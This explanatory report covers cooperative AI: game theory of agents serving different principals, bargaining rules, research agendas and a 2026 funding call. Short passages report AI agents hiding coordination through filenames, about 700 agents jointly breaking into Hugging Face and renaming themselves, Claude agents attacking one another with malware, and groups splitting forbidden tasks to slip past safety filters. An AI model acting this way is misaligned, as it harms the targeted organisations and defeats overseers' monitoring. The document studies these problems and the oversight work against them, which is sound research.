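# Cooperative AI: bargaining, consensus and the monitoring of groups of AI agents

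## The cooperation problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems that serve different people or organisations can reach outcomes good for all of them, even when their aims partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the field's founding paper, defined it as AI research that tries to "help individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". Joint welfare means how well the parties do, taken together. The definition covers both AI systems that deal with each other directly and tools, such as translation software, that help people deal with one another. The skills involved are understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions.

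The field has also been described in other ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What is Cooperative AI?*, a unit of an introductory course, gives its focus as "improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". In the beginner's guide *Cooperative AI* (2024), a member of the Foundation's staff explained cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many other agents. The same writer had collected six descriptions of the field while preparing for a job interview, and concluded that researchers had not yet agreed on one. The 2020 wording is the easiest to work with because it leads to a question that can be answered, which is whether particular parties could jointly do better with the options they have.

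### Agents and principals

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders or running code. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" to mean the person, group or other entity that an agent acts for.

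Suppose a bakery and a hotel buy flour from the same mill, and all three firms use AI agents to handle the trade. The buyers' agents look for low prices and convenient delivery days, while the mill's agent looks for high prices and full lorries. Each firm is the principal of its own agent, and the three agents form a multi-principal system because they interact but answer to different principals. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) also uses a buyer's agent and a seller's agent as its example of this situation, in which no single party controls all the agents or has everyone's trust. If the hotel instead ran five agents, one for each of its kitchens, they could still get in each other's way, but the hotel's manager could settle the matter with an instruction.

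### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the tools for analysing such situations come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is by that player's own standards. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents differ in some ways from the players game theorists traditionally study.

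Here is a game for the two purchasing agents. The bakery holds the mill's Monday delivery slot and the hotel holds the Friday slot. Each slot is worth 1 to the firm that holds it and 2 to the other firm, and a firm can make use of both. By midnight each agent must tell the mill whether to keep its slot or give it to the other firm. Neither agent sees the other's choice, and no contract binds them. The payoffs are these, with the bakery's first:

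| | Hotel gives | Hotel keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the usual story, in which two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. It also gives a version in which two people may swap coloured caps, and the delivery-slot example follows that version. By convention, giving is called "cooperating" and keeping is called "defecting", which implies no blame here.

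The bakery gets 1 more if its agent keeps than if it gives, whatever the hotel's agent does. If the hotel's agent gives, the bakery gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If the hotel's agent keeps, the bakery gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. An action that is better than every alternative whatever the others do is a *dominant* action (called *strictly dominant* in textbooks). The bakery's agent can identify its dominant action from its own payoffs alone. The hotel's agent has the same payoffs, so both keep, and each firm gets 1 when it could have had 2 if both had given.

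The outcome in which both keep is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. An agent that switched to giving, alone, would drop from 1 to 0. No other outcome in the table is an equilibrium, because if both give, either agent can move from 2 to 3 by keeping, and if only one gives, the giver can move from 0 to 1 by keeping. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians whom historians usually credit with discovering the game, seem to have cared about it for this reason. They thought it counted against the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions.

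A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Going from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement. Going from (0, 3) to (2, 2) is not, because the hotel loses 1, even though the total rises from 3 to 4. The equilibrium is flawed because two agents that each choose well for their own firm end up at (1, 1), the only cell in the table from which a Pareto improvement is possible.

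The argument doesn't assume selfishness. The bakery could be a charity that wants the extra slot to feed more people, and the hotel could be a hospice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may do worse by those goals than if they had not acted rationally. The basic argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. A party does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Dafoe and colleagues use payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, which give the same game for this purpose.

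The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case of a *social dilemma*. In the classic definition, from *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, no matter what the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of Dawes's examples is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, where officials asked residents to leave their cars at home. One car's exhaust makes a negligible difference, so each resident does better to drive, yet everyone breathes worse air if all drive than if all cycle. The definition compares payoffs only within each person, so applying it doesn't require weighing one resident's convenience against another's health.

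The delivery game extends to any number of buyers in the same way. With ten buyers, each gift creates a value of 2, split evenly among the nine other firms. If all ten give, each firm gets 2. If all keep, each gets 1. A lone giver gets 0, and a lone keeper gets 3. A firm always gets exactly 1 more by keeping than by giving, whatever the other nine do.

### Games without a dilemma

Many interactions have a different structure. Suppose the two purchasing agents must both fill in a shared order sheet using one of two file formats. Each firm gets 1 if the formats match and 0 if they don't, and neither firm cares which format is used. This is a *pure coordination game*. It has two obvious equilibria, one for each format, and both give each firm the highest possible payoff. Neither agent gains from a mismatch, but if they pick at random, they will mismatch half the time. They can avoid this if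 one agent announces its choice and the other follows, since the first has no reason to lie and the second has no reason to choose differently.

Agents that have no shared convention and don't exchange messages can often fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although every driver had the same aim, the two copies together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

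A game is pure coordination only if the agents' aims are identical. Two agents that each seek the same prize for their own principal have symmetrical aims, not identical ones, since only one can win. If the mill has a single spare sack of flour and will hand it to either the bakery or the hotel, whatever one firm gains the other loses. In such a *zero-sum* game, no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Chess, go and two-player poker are zero-sum. When there is a third player, however, two of the players can usually gain together, if only at the third's expense. The bakery and the hotel, while competing for the sack, could both gain at the mill's expense by agreeing to bid low for everything else.

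*Mixed-motive* games lie between these two extremes: the players' interests overlap but don't coincide. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* describes these games as the field's main focus. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example, but not every mixed-motive game is a dilemma. Suppose the mill offers the two buyers a cheap joint delivery on one day of their choosing, and the bakery prefers Monday while the hotel prefers Friday. Either day is an equilibrium, and both firms would prefer either day to no joint delivery. Hammond and colleagues call any outcome of a mixed-motive game that admits a Pareto improvement a "conflict". In that sense, the two firms are in conflict if each insists on its preferred day and they lose the joint delivery, even if there is no hostility between them.

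### Bargaining, consensus and monitoring

Groups of agents face several different jobs, and an agent that does one of them well may be no use at another.

*Bargaining* is settling a conflict of interest. Suppose the mill gains from selling a sack at any price above 10 and the bakery gains from buying at any price below 14. At 11 the bakery gains 3 and the mill gains 1, while at 13 the mill gains 3 and the bakery gains 1. Every price in this range is a Pareto improvement on no sale, but none is a Pareto improvement on another, so the agents need some other way to choose a price. They may lose the sale while they argue. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if talks fail, which here is a gain of zero for both.

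*Consensus* means settling on one decision. The three agents might each keep a copy of the delivery calendar, and the copies have to agree. The firms may not care much whether the lorry comes at nine or at ten, but the agents that still work properly must end up with the same entry, even if another agent crashes halfway through or sends "nine" to the bakery and "ten" to the hotel. Bargaining skill doesn't help with these faults or with a dropped connection.

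*Monitoring* is the job of noticing when the group itself misbehaves. If the two purchasing agents stop outbidding each other, each low bid is unremarkable on its own, and an inspector who read only the bakery's records would find an agent buying cheap flour, as instructed. Someone has to compare the two sets of bids to see the pattern. The agents have cooperated successfully for the buyers, but at the mill's expense. Agents may also hide their coordination. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI researchers disclosed in August 2026 that agents attacking the AI company Hugging Face had used filenames as a hidden message board.

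### Obeying a principal and getting along with others

In the games above, the agents faithfully pursued their firms' payoffs. Real agents may not, which is a separate problem from cooperation. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish problems of *control*, where an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences, from problems of *cooperation*, where the agents fail to work well together. If the bakery's agent orders rye when the baker asked for wheat, that is a control problem and doesn't involve the hotel. Either kind of problem can come from wrong aims or a lack of skill. Dafoe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe alignment, the work of giving an AI system the preferences its principal intends, as "vertical" coordination. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination among several principals,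 and takes the preferences as given.

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. If these payoffs match the passengers' preferences exactly, control is perfect. The motorway is dominant (3 against 2 if the other car is there, 6 against 0 if it isn't), so both passengers get 3. If the cars split up, the passengers would get 6 and 2, a higher total. But this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the passenger on the beach road would be worse off by 1. Splitting up becomes a Pareto improvement only if the cars can take turns or the passenger on the motorway compensates the other. A payment of 2 would leave both with 4.

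Sourbut and colleagues proved that there are games with two players and two actions each in which both agents share their principals' preferences and play flawlessly, yet the only Nash equilibrium loses almost the whole range between the best and worst possible welfare. For example, in a version of the delivery game with a wider range of payoffs, a lone keeper gets 100, two givers get 99 each, two keepers get 1 each, and a lone giver gets 0. Keeping is still better by 1 whatever the other agent does, so both agents keep, and each firm gets 1 instead of 99.

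Building kinder agents can remove the dilemma, but it also makes them easier to exploit. Suppose that the bakery's agent values each unit of gain to the hotel at some fraction *w* of a unit to the bakery. In the original delivery game, giving lowers the bakery's payoff by 1 and raises the hotel's by 2, so the agent's score changes by 2*w* − 1. If *w* is above one half, giving is the dominant action, and if both agents are built this way the dilemma disappears. But the bakery's agent will now give its slot away even to a hotel whose agent keeps everything, which leaves the bakery with 0. Unless the baker also values the hotel's gains this much, the cooperation problem has become a control problem, because the agent no longer does what the baker wants. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers the objection that kinder agents would make its focus on mixed motives unnecessary, and answers that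 developers have clear financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

In practice, failures of cooperation and control can occur together. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set three groups of Claude agents to work on one virtual machine and told each group to convert a system written in Python into a different programming language. The groups began attacking one another to compete for working space, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026). One company ran the test, so incompatible instructions can evidently cause conflict even between agents with the same owner. The attacks were also a control problem, because the researchers had not expected them and the agents turned to malware to finish a code conversion task.

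## Why agents that each serve their owner can still fail together

Dafoe and colleagues gave cooperative AI three goals: to build agents with the skills that cooperation requires, to build tools that help groups of people and machines cooperate, and to learn about cooperation through AI research more generally. Whether these goals need a field of their own, apart from the work of making each AI system safe, depends on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

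1. Many AI agents that answer to different principals will interact.
2. Their aims will partly conflict.
3. Agents that each act well for their own principal can leave every principal worse off.
4. Courts, reputations and the other institutions that help people out of such situations will not carry over to AI agents unchanged.
5. So safety work on single agents is not enough.

### How strong the premises are

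The claim that many agents with different owners will interact is mostly a forecast. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for a 2026 funding call, most agents that work together today are on a team run by one owner, and groups of agents with different owners are only beginning to appear. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organisations to soon negotiate and trade with one another. The company builds AI systems, so it has an interest in this forecast, but it also knows more than most outsiders about what companies are preparing to release.

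Partial conflict is an easier assumption to defend, because complete conflict and complete harmony are both special cases. There are 144 games with two players, two actions each, and no ties in how a player ranks the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Every game appears four times in that total, since relabelling either player's actions doesn't change the game. The two rankings are exact opposites in 24 of the 576 pairs, which is 6 of the 144 games, and identical in another 6 games. In the other 132, the players' interests partly overlap. This count gives every game equal weight, although some arise more often than others in the real world. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is rare in practice too, but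 they don't show it.

AI researchers had nevertheless paid a lot of attention to pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues sorted citations to research on interacting agents by the kind of game studied. In machine learning papers, 10 to 15% of these citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

The delivery-slot game in the previous section shows that serving each owner well can leave both worse off, but it doesn't show that this happens often. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the 144 games in which both players have a dominant action but would both be better off at another outcome. If keeping is dominant for both, a lone giver does worse than when both keep, so only the outcome where both give can be better for both. Each player must then rank the four outcomes in the usual order for a prisoner's dilemma, and only one game has those rankings.

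Agents can also fail together when defecting isn't dominant. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) defines social dilemmas broadly enough to include these cases. Mutual cooperation must still be better than mutual defection, cooperating alone, and the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. There must also be some *greed*, which is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, or some *fear*, which is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. In the delivery game both are 1.

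In Stag Hunt, agents may defect out of fear, but not greed. With Clifton's payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, so two wary agents can end up with 1 each even though neither wants to exploit the other. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the motive is greed rather than fear. Both get 0 if both swerve, a lone swerver gets −1 while the other driver gets 1, and each gets −10 if they crash. If the drivers can't coordinate, one equilibrium is for each to drive straight one time in ten. They then crash in one encounter out of a hundred and average −0.1 each, although both would get 0 if they always swerved.

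Reputation and courts only partly restrain AI agents. A mill known for giving short measure can't easily change its identity, but the owner of a badly behaved agent can delete it and start a copy under a new name. Agents may also change their own names. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) reports 7,905 names for about 1,200 OpenAI agents that took part in one incident in July 2026, because the agents kept renaming themselves. A record of conduct is of little use if nobody knows whose it is. Courts can still try to reach the company behind the agents. According to Linford's *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its agents. But a lawsuit helps only when someone can identify the principal, and it is very slow compared with a negotiation between two programs.

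The conclusion follows from the premises, provided that "enough" means enough to prevent large and avoidable losses. Apart Research draws the same conclusion from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents divided up the work although no one had told any single agent to. The attack is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group will do. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because all the agents had the same owner, and an agent that did what OpenAI wanted would not have joined in.

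### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues group what cooperation requires into four capabilities, and introduce each with a small game in which the earlier ones don't suffice.

*Understanding* means taking proper account of what others want, believe and are likely to do. Suppose two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D. One prefers C whatever happens and would like company. The other is happy with either problem as long as they choose the same one. If both choose C, each gets a payoff of 1. If the flexible researcher chooses D while the colleague chooses C, the flexible researcher gets 0 and the colleague 0.5. With the payoffs in the paper, the flexible researcher should choose C only if the colleague is at least 52% likely to do so. A flexible researcher who knows the colleague's preferences can expect the colleague to choose C, and so should choose C too.

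*Communication* helps when a game has several equilibria and the players need to settle on one. In the paper's version of Stag Hunt, hunting hare gives 0 whatever the other player does. Hunting stag gives 1 if both do it and −1.2 to anyone who does it alone, so it is worth doing only if the other hunter is more than about 55% likely to join. Saying "stag" solves the problem, because a hunter who intended to go after hare would gain nothing by lying. Talk is much less useful in Chicken. Each driver wants the other to believe "I'm going straight", so each has a reason to say it and to pretend not to hear the other say it.

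*Commitment* means binding oneself. A driver who visibly can't turn leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. In the delivery game, if the bakery committed to giving unconditionally, the hotel could keep its slot and collect 3. The bakery has to commit to giving if and only if the hotel gives. The hotel then gets 2 by giving and 1 by keeping. Dafoe and colleagues mention a real example of conditional commitment, a compact under which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

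*Institutions* are shared rules and expectations, from driving on the left to a legal system. They can change the game itself. For example, if the mill fined any firm more than 1 for keeping its slot, giving would become the dominant action for both buyers.

Agents that are better at reasoning about each other can end up cooperating less. Suppose the bakery and the hotel play the delivery game ten times and both know it. Neither can be rewarded later for giving in the tenth round, so both will keep. Knowing this, they have no reason to give in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues note that this reasoning requires each player to know that the other knows the number of rounds, that the other knows that they know, and so on through about as many steps as there are rounds. Players who can't follow the chain that far may go on cooperating.

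In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors took the case to a wider audience in the journal *Nature*. *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground* urged scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social". It also called for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists, according to a summary by the University of Waterloo. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with the commentary's aims but doubted its methods. It favoured training agents together by trial and error, while Shah thought it might be better to start with a large language model and use human judgments to make it cooperative. Most agents are now built on language models, the starting point Shah suggested. Shah also thought that helping people cooperate with one another was the most promising of the field's aims, because it had the most room for improvement.

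### Catastrophic conflict, and what is peculiar to software

Clifton's agenda, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is narrower. It covers "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Its priority is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems or the people who use them, including war, extortion and long-lasting social dilemmas. Clifton gives these priority because the losses from a failed bargain may grow enormously with the power of the parties.

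Clifton uses the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational parties might fight. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or the thing they want may be impossible to divide. An example from another political scientist, Robert Powell, weakens the last explanation. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 10, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 2. If they fight, the first country can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and the second 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. If they trust the same war simulator, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the whole territory, which raises their expected payoffs to 6 and 4. But private information can still keep them from agreeing on the odds, and the loser may be unable to commit to giving up the territory.

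AI could change both problems, because AI systems may become better than people at making credible commitments, modelling one another, and modifying themselves or creating successors. Clifton doesn't assume this will help, since an agent that can commit to a peace settlement can also commit to carrying out a threat.

Even unlimited data may not be enough to model another agent correctly. Rohin Shah summarises an example of Clifton's, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose that over thousands of rounds a responder has rejected every offer below $4. It may be building a reputation for toughness, or it may have committed itself to refusing such offers for good. Both explanations fit all the data, but in a final, one-off round a responder that only cared about its reputation would accept $1, while a committed one would refuse.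 A proposer that mistakes a committed responder for one protecting its reputation, and so offers $1, gets nothing.

Conitzer and Oesterheld start from the idea that others may be able to copy, simulate or inspect AI agents, which sets these agents apart from people and firms. Schmidt Sciences credits the two researchers with observing that such properties complicate familiar solutions and also make new ones possible.

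The delivery game illustrates both effects. Suppose the hotel's agent can run an exact copy of the bakery's agent before the midnight deadline, and gives its slot only if the copy gives. As long as the copy and the original choose alike, the bakery gets 2 if its agent gives and 1 if it keeps, which removes the dilemma without a contract or a court. But the mill could also run a copy of the bakery's agent, offer it one price after another, discover that it accepts anything below 14, and then charge the real agent 13.99. Similarly, inspecting an agent's code can prove that it will keep a promise, but may also reveal its owner's highest price.

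### The funding call of June 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, generally doesn't fund work on aligning one agent with one person. Its grants were mostly modest, ranging from £10,000 to £385,000 with a median of about £150,000, according to its *Research Grants 2025*. It also supports doctoral students, although its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* pays for computing and conferences but no longer covers living costs.

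On June 11, 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, in a funding call worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. The Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on August 8, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in autumn. As of early December, they do not appear to have named any recipients.

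Schmidt Sciences divides the agenda into four clusters. *Sandboxes and testbeds* are controlled environments, such as simulated marketplaces, in which researchers can watch many agents interact over long periods. They come first because results from the rest of the agenda are hard to compare without them. A good testbed needs many agents, and they must behave like the most advanced ones. Both requirements draw on the same computing budget, so the funders suggest trying smaller models as stand-ins. *The science of agent networks* studies how the properties of single agents produce the behaviour of a population. One question is whether a group can split a forbidden task into pieces that would each pass a safety filter.

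*Strengthening agent infrastructure* covers the systems agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. Companies are already adopting standards for this, such as A2A, which agents use to exchange messages. Schmidt Sciences considers these standards more useful than secure. It wants researchers to test and repair them because it expects them to be hard to replace once everyone depends on them. *Multi-agent oversight and control* includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agents that caused it, and slowing or stopping a population that has become unstable.

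The call excludes many topics, including the safety of single agents, solutions that need one party in charge of all the agents, commercial products, purely conceptual work, and unequal access to capable agents. It also leaves out AI that helps people cooperate, the aim that Rohin Shah found most promising, so it is much narrower than the field Dafoe and colleagues described.

The funders also exclude "toy systems", such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory in realistic settings. In the delivery game, for example, agents can only give or keep, while a real purchasing agent could also email the hotel, offer to pay for the slot, lie about needing it or place a false order with the mill. How often an agent chooses to give in the game may not predict which of these it would do. Toy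 games are still good for proofs, because a single example is enough to show that faithful agents can fail together. Estimating how often they will fail requires something closer to real deployment.

### Objections

Companies seem likely to develop agent skills that benefit the buyer, such as finding a price that suits both sides, without charitable funding, because a firm whose agent can't close a deal will buy a better one. They have less reason to solve problems where the harm falls on somebody else. If two buyers' agents stop outbidding each other, neither buyer has a reason to complain, so the market may supply cooperation that harms the mill. A single firm also earns little by making a shared standard safer for everybody. The funders accept that companies will solve some of these problems, since they ask applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve theirs.

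Another objection is that many agents will be near-identical copies of a few models, and copies may coordinate without help. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does might reason that they will either both give or both keep, and that both giving is better. In the delivery game, suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability *r*. The expected payoff is 2*r* for giving and *r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 − 2*r*, for keeping, so giving is better if *r* is above 0.75. But philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way when its choice doesn't *cause* the other's, and Clifton lists this as an open question. Copies may also receive different instructions and see different information, and they can still come into conflict, as the Claude groups did when they attacked one another over working space. When copies do coordinate without help, the result may be bad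 for everyone else, as it was when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems together.

A more radical objection is that a single dominant, fully aligned system would have no equal to bargain with. Clifton agrees that a single dominant actor looks safer at first sight, at least once it has achieved dominance. But the contest to become that actor could be very dangerous, and scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest. If the system serves one person, everyone else still has conflicting interests but can no longer bargain over them. If it serves many people, it has to settle their conflicts itself, which requires some way to combine what they want. Dafoe and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can meet several reasonable conditions at once.

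The most troubling objection, which Dafoe and colleagues raise themselves, is that research on cooperation might do harm. Groups that cooperate well can exclude others or collude against them, as criminals do when they use reputation systems to trade. Understanding what people need makes it easier to extort money from them as well as to help them. And cooperation often depends on the threat of punishment, so it may be impossible to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to make threats.

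Their reply is the hypothesis that large and *broadly distributed* increases in cooperative skill tend to make the world better off overall. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve will win about as often as before. They add that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic ones.

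The chess argument depends heavily on coercive skill being "broadly distributed". If the hotel can afford a much better agent than the bakery, their coercive skills don't cancel. The historical argument is weaker still, because states have used their internal cohesion to conquer their neighbours, and that kind of success is different from welfare. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest looking for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. One might be the ability to make contracts that take effect only when every party signs, because nobody can impose such a contract on another party as they could a threat. But these contracts wouldn't protect outsiders, since a price-fixing agreement that every party has signed can still harm customers.

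## Bargaining: dividing the gains, and why talks break down

Two agents that could both gain from a deal still have to choose among the possible deals. In the earlier flour sale, any price between 10 and 14 suited both the mill and the bakery. Game theorists call this a *bargaining problem*, which consists of the feasible outcomes (all the pairs of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing) and the disagreement point (the payoffs they get if they don't agree). A party's gain is its payoff minus its payoff at the disagreement point.

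### Rules for dividing a gain

Suppose the mill offers the bakery and the hotel 100 free sacks of flour if they can agree how to divide them. If they can't, neither gets any, so the disagreement point is zero for both. The bakery can use every sack, and *x* sacks are worth *x* to it. The hotel badly needs the first few sacks but has less use for each further one. The value of its share is the square root of the number of sacks, so it values 25 sacks at 5 and all 100 at 10.

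In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Here the product is *x* × √(100 − *x*), which is highest when the bakery gets 66.7 sacks and the hotel 33.3. At that split, moving one sack either way changes each firm's gain by about 1.5%. At any other split, some transfer would raise one firm's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's.

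In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could gain. The bakery could gain at most 100 and the hotel at most 10, so their rule requires *x*/100 = √(100 − *x*)/10. The bakery therefore gets 61.8 sacks and the hotel gets 38.2, which gives each firm 61.8% of its maximum gain.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares such rules and shows that these two have a lot in common. Both leave no possible joint gain unused, treat the parties impartially, and give the same answer whatever units each party uses for its payoff. They differ on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the axiom that removing an outcome the rule didn't choose should not change the choice. Suppose the bakery only has room for 80 sacks. Under Nash's rule it still gets 66.7, because that division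 is still possible and still has the highest product. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, its share falls from 61.8 to 54.2 because its maximum is now 80, even though it still has room for 61.8.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with *monotonicity*. If you can now get at least as much as before for any given gain to the other party, and the other party's maximum hasn't changed, you shouldn't end up with less. Nash's rule can break this axiom. Suppose two agents can choose payoffs of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or use a weighted lottery to decide among them. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). If (100, 70) becomes available too, the second agent's prospects improve, but Nash's rule now selects (100, 70), which gives that agent 5 less. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both agents' payoffs would rise from 75 to 76.9.

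Other rules require comparing one party's payoff with the other's. The *utilitarian* rule maximises the sum of the payoffs, while the *egalitarian* rule maximises the smaller gain. The table shows how many sacks the bakery gets under each rule, first with the payoffs above and then with the hotel's payoff multiplied by 10, which makes all 100 sacks worth 100 to either firm.

| Rule | Bakery's sacks, original scale | Bakery's sacks, hotel's payoff × 10 |
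|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Utilitarian | 99.75 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The flour is the same in every column. Anyone using the utilitarian or egalitarian rule must first decide how to weigh a unit of benefit to the hotel against a unit of benefit to the bakery.

### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's rule and its rivals describe what a fair arbitrator might choose. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two self-interested parties would settle on without one. In his model, two agents divide a prize worth 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-proposal in the next round. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each round of delay multiplies the value of the prize by a *discount factor* *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient agent.

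If both agents have the same *d*, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Let *x* be the share that an agent can expect when it is its turn to propose.
2. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round. It will then get *x*, which is worth *dx* now.
3. So it accepts any offer of at least *dx* and refuses anything lower.
4. The proposer therefore offers exactly *dx* and keeps 1 − *dx*.
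5. The proposer's share is *x* by definition, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, the first mover gets 0.526 and the other agent 0.474. The other agent accepts at once, because waiting a round to get 0.526 would also be worth 0.474. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. If agents could rely on empty threats, such as never accepting less than 0.9, almost any split could be a Nash equilibrium.

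Patience matters much more than moving first. If the first mover has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other agent 0.4, the first mover gets 0.94 of the gains. If their discount factors are swapped, the first mover gets 0.16.

The model also gives Nash's rule some support that doesn't depend on the rule's axioms. Suppose the bakery and the hotel bargain over the 100 sacks in this way, each with a discount factor of 0.9. The bakery gets 70.1 sacks if it makes the first offer and 63.1 if the hotel does. As both sides lose less from delay, both numbers approach 66.7, the bakery's share under Nash's rule.

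### When each side has a secret

Rubinstein's agents always reach agreement because each knows exactly what the other wants, which real negotiators usually don't know. Private information is one of the three explanations for war that Clifton borrowed from James Fearon. The others are an inability to commit and stakes that can't be divided. All three can also break up a commercial negotiation.

Suppose only the bakery knows what a sack is worth to it, and only the mill knows what a sack costs to produce. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 14. A sale can benefit both whenever the value exceeds the cost, but the bakery has a reason to understate its value and the mill to overstate its cost. If both do so, they may miss such a sale.

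Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no clever procedure can get rid of this problem. Their theorem applies when the value and the cost are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so that a sale may or may not be worthwhile. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- The sale happens whenever the value exceeds the cost, and never otherwise.
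- Each party does best by reporting its private number honestly, if the other does too.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The honesty condition doesn't exclude haggling or bluffing. If the parties would bluff in some procedure, a mediator who knew their strategies could do the bluffing for them, and they would have no reason to lie to the mediator.

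A simple scheme shows why the conditions conflict. The bakery has no reason to lie if it pays the mill's reported cost, because its own report then affects whether it buys but not the price. Likewise, the mill has no reason to lie if it receives the bakery's reported value. But if the value is 13 and the cost is 11, the bakery pays 11 and the mill receives 13, so somebody else must supply the missing 2. The theorem implies that no other scheme avoids such a subsidy.

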